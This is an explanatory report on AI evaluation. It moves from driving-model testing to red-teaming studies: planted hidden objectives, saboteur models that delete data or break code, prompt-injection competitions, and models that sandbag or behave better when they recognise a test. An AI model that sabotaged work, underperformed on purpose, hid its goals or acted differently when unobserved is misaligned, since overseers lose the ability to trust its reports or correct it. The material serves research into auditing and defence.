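Suppose a driving model runs in shadow in a car that a person drives at 10 metres per second. Every second, the model receives a camera image and plans a course that points 1° too far left.

In this open-loop test, the log records that the model is 1° off, but the person steers correctly, so the next image comes from the middle of the lane. The model is again 1° off, and after an hour its average error is still 1°.

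In a closed-loop test, the model steers the car. After one second the car is 17 centimetres to the left of the person's path, and the next image comes from a car that is off centre and pointing left. If the model steers back, the error stays small. If it turns another 1° to the left each second, the car is 52 centimetres off after two seconds and more than a metre off after three. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line during the third second. By then the camera shows a view that careful human drivers rarely see, so a model that learned from their driving may make larger errors.

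This problem affects triage less because a mistake about one patient barely changes the information the model receives about the next. An open-loop comparison is therefore more informative for separate decisions than for driving, air traffic control or any long task in which each step affects the next.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Researchers have measured, mostly in simulators, how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving. They express the result as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

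In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models and, at several stages of training, had each attempt 25 trips in CARLA, a simulated town with traffic. They compared the share of trips completed with the squared error in steering on recorded drives. Among the half of the models with the lower errors, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39. One model crashed in every trial, while another with a similar error completed most of them. The strength of the correlation rose to 0.77 when the test images included views from cameras pointing 30° to each side, which resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course.

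In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop tests could favour opposite designs. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, and scored planners out of 100 on 1,118 scenarios. A small neural network that ignored all other vehicles came first in open loop with 86, but scored only 54 in closed loop when the surrounding cars could react. A set of driving rules more than twenty years old scored 38 in open loop and 77 in closed loop. In one scenario, the rule-based planner took a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score even though the car stayed safely on the road. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the main reasons the two scores disagree.

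Later work improved the open-loop scores. NAVSIM, now a standard benchmark, checks whether a four-second plan avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, rather than how closely it matches the human's path. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage, in which the planner also responds to artificial views prepared in advance from positions near the human's path. Views close to where the planner's first plan would have ended count the most. Across 83 planners, the two-stage scores had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop scores in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for the one-stage scores and almost zero for distance from the human's path.

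Results from other simulators are less encouraging. Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of one basic model on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Two of the measures that performed best in Codevilla and colleagues' study correlated with the overall driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. A new measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain reached 0.69. Aich and colleagues also tried it on a radio-controlled car, one of the few physical tests in this literature. On the longer routes, a plain average of the errors predicted the driving score better than the new measure did.

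Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight driving systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between scores on NAVSIM and on a closed-loop benchmark. With only eight systems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The system that ranked third on NAVSIM, and best on all of NAVSIM's safety measures, came fifth in closed loop. It drove so cautiously that it lost points for slowness and running out of time. Driving a little slowly barely lowers the score of a four-second plan, but over a whole route it can mean missing a green light and waiting through the red.

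Comparing versions of a single design may be easier. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from the self-driving car company Waymo, closed-loop failures fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power for training, much as open-loop error did. But *iPad* (2025), which compared two forms of one driving model using 20 saved versions of each, found that better open-loop scores for avoiding collisions went with worse closed-loop driving. This may be because the other cars in the open-loop test followed their recorded paths and never reacted.

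A high score can also hide a basic weakness. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six published driving models on 269 turns in three simulators reconstructed from real drives. The four models with NAVSIM scores succeeded on 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns under a strict rule. When they had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 9% to 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even under a more lenient rule.

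Gao and colleagues then changed the car's direction to find out why. Rotating the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction made three models, including one the researchers had trained themselves, fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. Correcting each plan for the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction fixed three.

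### How staff will react

A shadow run also cannot show what staff will do with the AI's answers, because they don't see them during the run. In the 1,000-case example, the shadow log would be the same however staff later used those answers, but the number of correct decisions could differ. Suppose staff keep their own answer whenever the AI agrees with it. They would be right in 940 cases if they ignored the AI in the 75 disagreements, 935 if they always followed it, 975 if they always chose the right answer, and 900 if they always chose the wrong one.

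The assumption that staff keep their own answer in the other cases may also fail. A nurse who expects the model to catch dangerous cases may examine patients less carefully, so the 94% accuracy measured during the silent run would no longer hold. A shadow run can count the warnings each shift would have received, which helps identify a model that would overwhelm its users. It can't show how many false alarms it would take for them to stop reading the warnings.

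### Partial remedies

A randomised trial deals with several of these problems at once. The hospital decides by chance which patients' nurses see the model's output, then compares the outcomes of the two groups. The comparison includes the effects of treatment and of staff following, ignoring or over-trusting the model. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 94% to 95%, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 8,100 patients in each group, which would take 81 days at 200 arrivals a day. Rarer outcomes, such as deaths, usually require far more patients. If nurses treat patients in both groups, what they learn from the model may also affect how they treat patients whose output they cannot see, so the hospital might have to randomise by shift or ward.

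Randomisation can also fill in missing outcomes. A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants its officers would refuse, accepting some extra defaults, to see whether they repay. A court could hardly justify releasing defendants it considers dangerous for the same purpose.

A canary release is in effect a small trial if the hospital chooses the patients at random, but results from quiet mornings alone may not apply on a crowded night. At ten patients a day, a 60-day canary release covers 600 people. Even if the model made no dangerous errors in that time, the rule of three would only put the rate of such errors below 1 in 200.

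Closed-loop simulation can show how errors build up without putting anyone at risk, if the simulator is realistic. Gao and colleagues found that five of the models they tested, including their own, each did best on the simulator its developers had used for training or for reporting results. On average, these five passed 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two simulators. One model passed 68% in one simulator and 9% in another, so a good result in a single simulator is weak evidence of how a model will drive on real roads. Simulating an emergency department would also require simulating nurses, and a silent run provides no data on how real nurses respond to the model.

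## Experiments on how much red teams find

A red team that finds 30 flaws in a model cannot tell whether 3 or 300 remain. To measure what testers miss, researchers plant a flaw in a model and give the model to human testers or automated tools without revealing the flaw. They also let large numbers of people attack models and record every attempt, so they can count how many attacks fail for each one that succeeds.

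### Planted flaws

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the scores used to train a model instead of doing what its developers want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. It also cites an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which testers who could only send messages and read the replies could not identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

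A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards its members know the answer, but a program can start afresh as often as the researchers like. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three AI agents that do this work. One of them, the investigator, could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It solved the game that Marks and colleagues had set in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often failed because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When another program pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. If the runs had been independent and pooling had lost no correct answers, four runs would have been enough to reach that figure, so the runs probably shared many of their mistakes. Anthropic had used this game while developing the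 agent, and warns that the results may not be representative.

The second agent received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Confirming a suspected flaw therefore seems much easier than discovering an unsuspected one, although the two agents worked on different models. The third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel without knowing what to look for, and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many other suspicious transcripts, which a person had to read to find the real problems.

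### Why some planted flaws are harder to find

Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger set of test models to find out what affects the hit rate. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, training four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all. The behaviours included flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from fictional documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised admissions.

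An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had a second model write a varied batch of prompts and returned all the answers at once, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

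How a model had learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. One likely reason for the difference is that a model trained on written descriptions of its behaviour can repeat them when questioned.

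Behaviours that appeared only in narrow circumstances were also easy to miss. Some models gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this with chat alone. With one of the better tools, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. It succeeded because the tool's output mentioned people from Anthropic and the agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies. In other cases the agent had the evidence but misread it. Summaries of conversations with one model described the model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the agent mistook this for flattery and gave the wrong answer.

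We can learn little about false alarms from these hit rates. All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the agent was never tested on a model without one, and a run could count as successful even with nine wrong guesses.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an automated auditor that developers can use on ordinary models. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to test whether the model will deceive a client. An AI auditor then invents a scenario, plays the people and software in it, and adapts to the model's replies. An AI judge scores the transcript on 36 measures. Anthropic released the tool in October 2025 with results for 14 models on 111 instructions. Nobody had planted flaws in those models, so the scores compare one model with another, and Anthropic cautions that their absolute values mean little.

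Sheshadri and colleagues ran the first version of Petri on their 56 models, whose unusual behaviours were already known, and gave their agent summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations with each. The agent's success rate at identifying the behaviours fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. With the summaries, it identified a model's habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a strong bias towards animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and many pursued ideas that the summaries had suggested. Petri's standard instructions mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, so they directed the search away from milder behaviours. These figures do not apply to Petri 2.0, which Anthropic released in January 2026 with 70 new scenarios.

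The clearest evidence on false alarms comes from Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. Anthropic's internal version of Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, using the settings of a pre-release audit. A researcher who normally helps with those audits had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

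The researcher correctly classified all five models, three of which were saboteurs and two benign. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company at more than 97%, and the chance for each benign model at less than 50%. The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall report on each model left this evidence out, and the average scores of the other two saboteurs looked like those of the benign models. The researcher found these two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for troubling behaviour.

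With so few models, even a perfect result leaves the auditor's true error rates very uncertain. An auditor who catches only 37% of sabotaging models like these would still have a 5% chance of catching three out of three. The false alarm rate is even less certain, because an auditor who wrongly flags 78% of benign models would have the same 5% chance of clearing two out of two.

Some differences between these models and those in a real release made the saboteurs easier to catch, while others made them harder to catch. The saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and they sabotaged some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. But the benign versions behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, so the saboteurs stood out less. Treutlein and colleagues say all three would have been trivial to spot if compared with models as well behaved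 as the released ones. They expect a model to be much harder to catch if its sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or if it recognises an audit and behaves well until the audit is over.

### Attack competitions

The organisers of a red-teaming competition know how many attempts each success took, although they have no full list of the system's flaws to check the results against. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition, held in March and April 2025, to attack AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a shopping account. Participants won money for making agents break the rules they had been given in a simulated setting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which participants could only place instructions in material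 that the agent would read, such as a web page or a file. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign that anything was wrong.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| **Models** | 22 | 13 |
| **Scenarios** | 44 | 41 |
| **Attempts** | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| **Successes** | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
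| **Successes per 100 attempts** | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| **Prize money** | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Attacks succeeded against every model in both competitions. In the later one, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack in either competition.

These rates depend on what the organisers count. Zou and colleagues also divided successes by user sessions instead of attempts, which gave an average of 12.7%, with 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside material and 5.7% for direct requests. In the later competition, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it to the judges. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. The success rate over all attempts was 3.2%, and a developer could quote that figure alone to reassure people.

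Zou and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on each of the others, and many worked again. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. One attack template, with small changes, worked in about half of the scenarios on three Google models and in a third of them on models from Cohere and Meta. A red team can therefore learn something about a new model by trying attacks that worked on its predecessors, but two products built on related models may also fail at the same time.

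To test transfer further, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attacks, most models had failed in nearly all scenarios. High rates are unsurprising for models that had been in the competition, since the researchers kept only attacks that had worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini were also highly susceptible, which is stronger evidence of transfer because neither had been in the competition.

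Attacks that work on one model do not always work on others. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen but failed against every closed model in the competition. A fixed set of old attacks also becomes less informative once developers have defended against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that attackers who adapt to a defence can often get past it, even if it appeared to stop the known attacks.

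Neither competition came close to finding everything there was to find. Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts for each model and got nearly straight lines, so the last thousand attempts produced about as many successes as the first thousand. But the 8,648 successes can't be counted as separate flaws, because the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. A participant who changed one word would have scored again. The straight lines could therefore come from a steady supply of new weaknesses or from repeated use of a few old ones.

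### People, programs and mixed teams

Ganguli and colleagues (2022) did early work using people to attack language models. Perez and colleagues (2022) pioneered the use of one language model to attack another, according to *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). Mulla and colleagues compared the two approaches using 400 days of records from Crucible, a public training site where users try to defeat protected language models. The records covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

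Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on. The rate was 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand, 76.9% for those who relied on programs alone, and 63.1% for those who combined the two. Users chose their own methods, so these rates don't show that adding manual work makes a program less effective. Some users may have turned to a program after failing by hand, which would leave the mixed group with the harder problems. The manual group also included people who sent a few messages and lost interest, while the users who wrote programs were probably more skilled or more determined to begin with.

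The researchers also had to infer which sessions were automated. They treated any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, and used other rules and AI judges for many of the rest. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions, while GPT-4o identified 881. Most uses of automation were probably clear enough to identify, but the exact size of automation's advantage is uncertain.

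On some challenges that rewarded an original idea, users who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster than those who succeeded with programs. The timing began at the first attempt and left out any time spent writing a program beforehand, so the real difference may have been larger.

Cost per attempt is a poor way to compare a human team with a program. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person but take less time to find each flaw. Averages over a crowd also understate what skilled people can do, because most attempts in an open competition may come from beginners or from people who send the same thing repeatedly. On Crucible, one user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total. A developer choosing between a team and a program would learn more from the number of distinct flaws each finds for the same money.

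How much a red team finds depends on how varied its attacks are, and a higher success rate does not automatically make them more varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a program that learned to attack through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on goals similar to those it had practised, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar goals. The untrained version's successful attacks were on average slightly more varied than those of the best trained versions. An extra reward for variety helped in some cases but made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

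Red-teaming appears to find more when it combines the work of people and programs. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that selects attacks from a library and adds its own. It succeeded 75% of the time with attacks designed by people and 78% with attacks it proposed itself. With both, the paper reports 82% in one place and 86% in another. The gain is modest, and it comes from mixing methods inside one program instead of having people work alongside it. In the saboteur audit, a person who read the program's transcripts raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to three.

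Choosing red-teamers from a wider group of people can also add variety. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US pilot in late 2024 whose online qualifying round was open to any resident aged 18 or over. It also describes a Singapore exercise on bias across nine countries and languages. A small team of security engineers might not think to look for an insult that only speakers of one of those languages would recognise.

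### Who decides what counts as a failure

All these success rates depend on a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. In most of the scenarios run by Dziemian and colleagues, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as marking an urgent email as read, which left little room for dispute. Whether the agent's final answer had hidden this from the user was a matter of degree, so an AI judge scored the answer out of ten, and it had to score above seven on every criterion. The organisers chose this threshold from experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, so a different one would have changed the success rates by an unknown amount.

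Zou and colleagues also used AI judges, and human experts from the British and American AI safety institutes were available to hear appeals. Appeals can correct wrongly rejected attacks, but participants have no reason to appeal when a wrongly accepted attack earns them a prize. The researchers later used a stricter AI judge to select attacks for their test set.

Failures are harder to judge when they involve a bad attitude or motive instead of a forbidden action. Anthropic calls Petri's score for "misaligned behavior" inherently subjective and expects reasonable people to disagree about it. To reduce the effect of any one judge, it had five models act as both auditors and judges in every combination, producing 2,775 scores for each model under test. It found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own company. Judges also sometimes flagged a transcript as misaligned when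 it was not misaligned under the written rules. Adding separate categories such as "disappointing behavior" reduced these errors, apparently because judges could then record a concern without labelling the transcript misaligned.

Treutlein and colleagues found that an AI judge's results depended heavily on how they worded its question. When they asked it to look for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, it found flaws even in the benign models. When they asked only for clear signs, such as destruction that a mistake could not explain, it found none in the benign models and some in every saboteur. Asking only for clear signs avoids false alarms but would miss careful sabotage, which is designed to look like a mistake.

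A second judge can reveal disagreement without settling who is right. There is little published evidence on how often human graders agree about these failures. Until there is more, a difference of a few percentage points between two studies with different judges is weak evidence of which model is safer.

### From experiments to real releases

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Testers in a planted-flaw experiment also know that there is something to find, while testers auditing a system before release don't know whether to keep looking.

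Planted flaws can also be harder to find than accidental ones. The researchers trained their 56 models to deny what they were doing, whereas a model with an accidental flaw has usually had no such training. Flattery and self-promotion showed up in ordinary answers, and the agent found them reliably with chat alone. Many natural flaws probably show up in ordinary answers too.

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked 11,060 transcripts from the same project for behaviour they had not planted. In about a fifth of them, the model had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11% of the examples ended with a message from the user instead of the model. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and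 repeated their experiments. Their check also flagged other odd behaviours, but these almost never recurred in about 17,000 further samples, so they may have been rare accidents. The search found a flaw that was common and easy to recognise, but it does not show how many rare or subtle flaws remained.

If the hit rates carry over to real releases, a clean audit provides only modest reassurance. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw like those in AuditBench, and an auditor never raises a false alarm. With a hit rate of 35.5%, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 6.7%. The chance falls to 4.5% with the best tool's hit rate of 58%, but only to 8% with the 22.2% hit rate for the hardest models. Even these figures assume that someone can pick the correct guess out of the agent's ten. More capable auditors should do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but developers will also use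 them on more capable models, which may be better at hiding flaws.

Competition results need to be adjusted for the participants' incentives. Zou and colleagues paid for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model. Someone with a working attack can earn more by reusing it than by working for a week on an unfamiliar weakness. Participants also had no reason to report a failure outside the listed scenarios. Prizes came to about $2.80 per success in that competition and $4.60 in the later one. A criminal who could empty a company's bank account would have reason to put far more effort into a single attack.

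Other conditions made the attackers' work easier than in practice. Participants in the later competition could read the conversation leading up to their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single attack, although attackers who could respond to the agent over several turns might do better. Changes during a competition also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 was added to the earlier competition late, after participants had had time to develop their methods, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised the measured success rate of attacks against it.

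## Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

A clean red-team result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test. Suppose an AI agent would delete incriminating files in 5% of tempting situations in real use, but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. A red team that stages 100 such situations would see an average of 0.5 failures and have a 61% chance of seeing none. If it saw none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, below the true 5%. Staging more situations would not correct the error, because the measured rate would settle at 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

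The red team could discard every run in which the agent said it was in a test, but this works only if the agent says so whenever it recognises one. If it says so in 60 of the 90 runs where it recognises the test, the 40 runs left include 30 in which it recognised the test without saying so. The measured rate rises to 1.25%, which is still only a quarter of the true rate.

### Telling tests from use, and saying so

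A model may be able to tell tests from real use without mentioning it, and may mention it without acting differently. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether a model can recognise a test, whether it says so, and whether its behaviour changes.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks, real conversations and records of AI agents at work, and asked models which came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. Both people and models did better on agents' work than on chats.

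Larger models seem to be better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. It excludes Alibaba's Qwen models because their results were anomalous, so the trend may be less regular than it looks.

Models that comment more often on being tested are not always better at recognising tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that an early version of the model commented on being in a test in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when AISI asked the model to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as its predecessors. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*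 that unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the share of tests that the model identified when AISI asked it afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. A developer who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may suggest the idea to it, so its answer does not show whether it had already recognised the test. A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate, because a model that called every conversation a test would detect 100% of tests.

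Researchers have tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a simple formula called a linear probe on six open-weight models. At each model's best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But no model showed even a weak sign of awareness in more than 6.1% of its answers, and the probe could barely predict which answers those were. For four of the six models, the probe's strongest correlation with these signs was no higher than that of a randomly chosen formula. The models may have recognised tests without mentioning it, but the test prompts also differed from the real ones in topic, style and length, and the probe may have partly detected those differences.

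Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. The sign gave them a known answer against which to check three kinds of method for detecting that classification from the model's internals. None of the methods had access to the sign's meaning. The best version of each kind had a median AUROC of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively across four sets of prompts. Developers can't yet rely on any of them to show that a model hasn't recognised a test when it doesn't mention one.

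### Experiments that change the recognition

Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, reported that Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed that it was highly aware of being tested. This correlation does not show that the awareness caused the honesty. Models' reasoning tends to mention a test when the scenario is blatant, and a blatant invitation to commit fraud may also be the easiest kind to refuse. To find the cause, researchers have to vary the model's awareness of the test while keeping the scenario the same.

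In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking instructions, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they removed it. They could not rule out that recognising the tests accounted for part of the improvement.

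Anthropic researchers picked 14 directions in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seemed to represent tests, fiction or fakery, and suppressed them while running the model through scenarios that encouraged misbehaviour.

| | Cases | Remarks about tests, unaltered | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour with suppression | Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staged temptations** | 100 | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
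| **Research sabotage** | 50 | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| **Financial crimes** | not given | 10% | 0 | 0 | not given |

On the staged temptations, suppressing most of the directions produced misbehaviour in 1% to 5% of cases or none, and suppressing ten random directions produced none. The highest figure was picked from 14 tries, so chance may have inflated it. Still, it is close to Sonnet 4's rate, so recognising the test could explain most of the newer model's apparent improvement on the staged temptations, but only a small part of it on research sabotage. A fairer comparison would also suppress recognition in Sonnet 4, which may have behaved better too when it noticed a test.

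In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When a test-related direction in its activations was suppressed, it deleted them. This suggests that the model had recognised the test without saying so, and that this contributed to its refusal. But the altered model also deleted the files without visibly deliberating, and Anthropic acknowledges that the suppression may instead have damaged its reasoning.

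Similar experiments on later Claude models have mostly found small effects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, a reader's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern and says that misbehaviour stayed below that of an unaltered Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports a larger rise in deceptive behaviour than in earlier models. The last two are second-hand accounts, so they are weak evidence of a difference between models. Remarks about tests have also become common again, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 made them significantly more often than earlier models.

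All the suppression experiments share a possible flaw. A direction that represents tests may also represent caution, in which case suppressing it would make the model less careful even if recognising the test had no effect on its behaviour. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found this overlap in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They located the neurons (individual units) whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was in a test, and held them at their usual level. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the model almost stopped making such remarks.

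Feng and colleagues then looked at harmful questions on which the model never mentioned a test, either with or without the change. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. Because the model had made no remarks about a test on these questions, losing such remarks could not have caused the drop. When the researchers restored only the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model directly towards refusing, about half of the lost refusals came back. Missing remarks explained 4% to 10% of the overall drop in refusals, and recognising a test without saying so could explain at most 39% to 47%. If recognition and refusal overlap in the same way in Claude, Anthropic's experiments overstate the effect of recognition, perhaps by half or more.

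Results from other open-weight models are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed remarks about tests and found at most small effects on the answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed the internal signal, which shifted safety behaviour in different directions in different models. So the effect is real in some models and scenarios, but nobody can yet use it to correct a red team's measured failure rate.

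### Strategy, habit or reasonable doubt

The effect is most worrying if it is strategic, meaning that a model behaves well in a test to avoid being retrained and then acts differently once it is in use. Apollo found signs that Sonnet 4.5 could reason about consequences in this way. It deliberately underperformed when clues suggested that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. But when Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested in longer audits, the extra misbehaviour was mostly passive compliance with harmful instructions, whereas a model that had been hiding its own goals might have been expected to start pursuing them.

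The effect could also be a habit learned from text. Training data contain many exams and discussions of how AI systems should behave in safety tests, so a prompt that resembles an exam may draw out an exemplary answer. Heidari and colleagues found that two Olmo models already distinguished tests from real prompts internally before any training as assistants. The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained added its sign to 99.7% of replies on a well-known multiple-choice exam, but to only 5.0% on a set of harmful requests used for safety testing. It seems to have reacted much more to the exam format than to whether the prompts were meant as a test.

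In many cases, though, suspicion is a reasonable response to a strange situation. During one of Anthropic's audits, a simulated user reversed his political opinions three times, each time as soon as Sonnet 4.5 offered a counterargument. The model replied that people do not change their minds like that and that he was probably testing it. A human reader might well have thought the same. Anthropic argues that if a real conversation were equally outlandish, it would be safer for the model to voice doubts than to play along. It also suggested that Opus 4.6 may consider whether it is being tested as part of spotting misuse, and would do the same with real users.

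Anthropic points out that earlier models may have recognised a scenario as fiction and misbehaved because they were playing a part. If so, recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open-weight models, reports that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when testers framed harmful requests as hypothetical.

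Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one feature of a tempting scenario at a time. They could keep the scenario plausible and vary only whether anyone will review the agent's actions. A strategic model should misbehave more when it expects no review, while a model acting from habit or reasonable doubt should change little. Researchers could then reword the same facts in the style of a benchmark question, which should affect behaviour most if the cause is habit. To test for reasonable doubt, they could show the model records of real but outlandish events and see whether it is as wary of them as it is of staged ones. However, a strategic model might not believe a promise that nobody is watching, so finding no difference in the review experiment would not rule out the strategic explanation.

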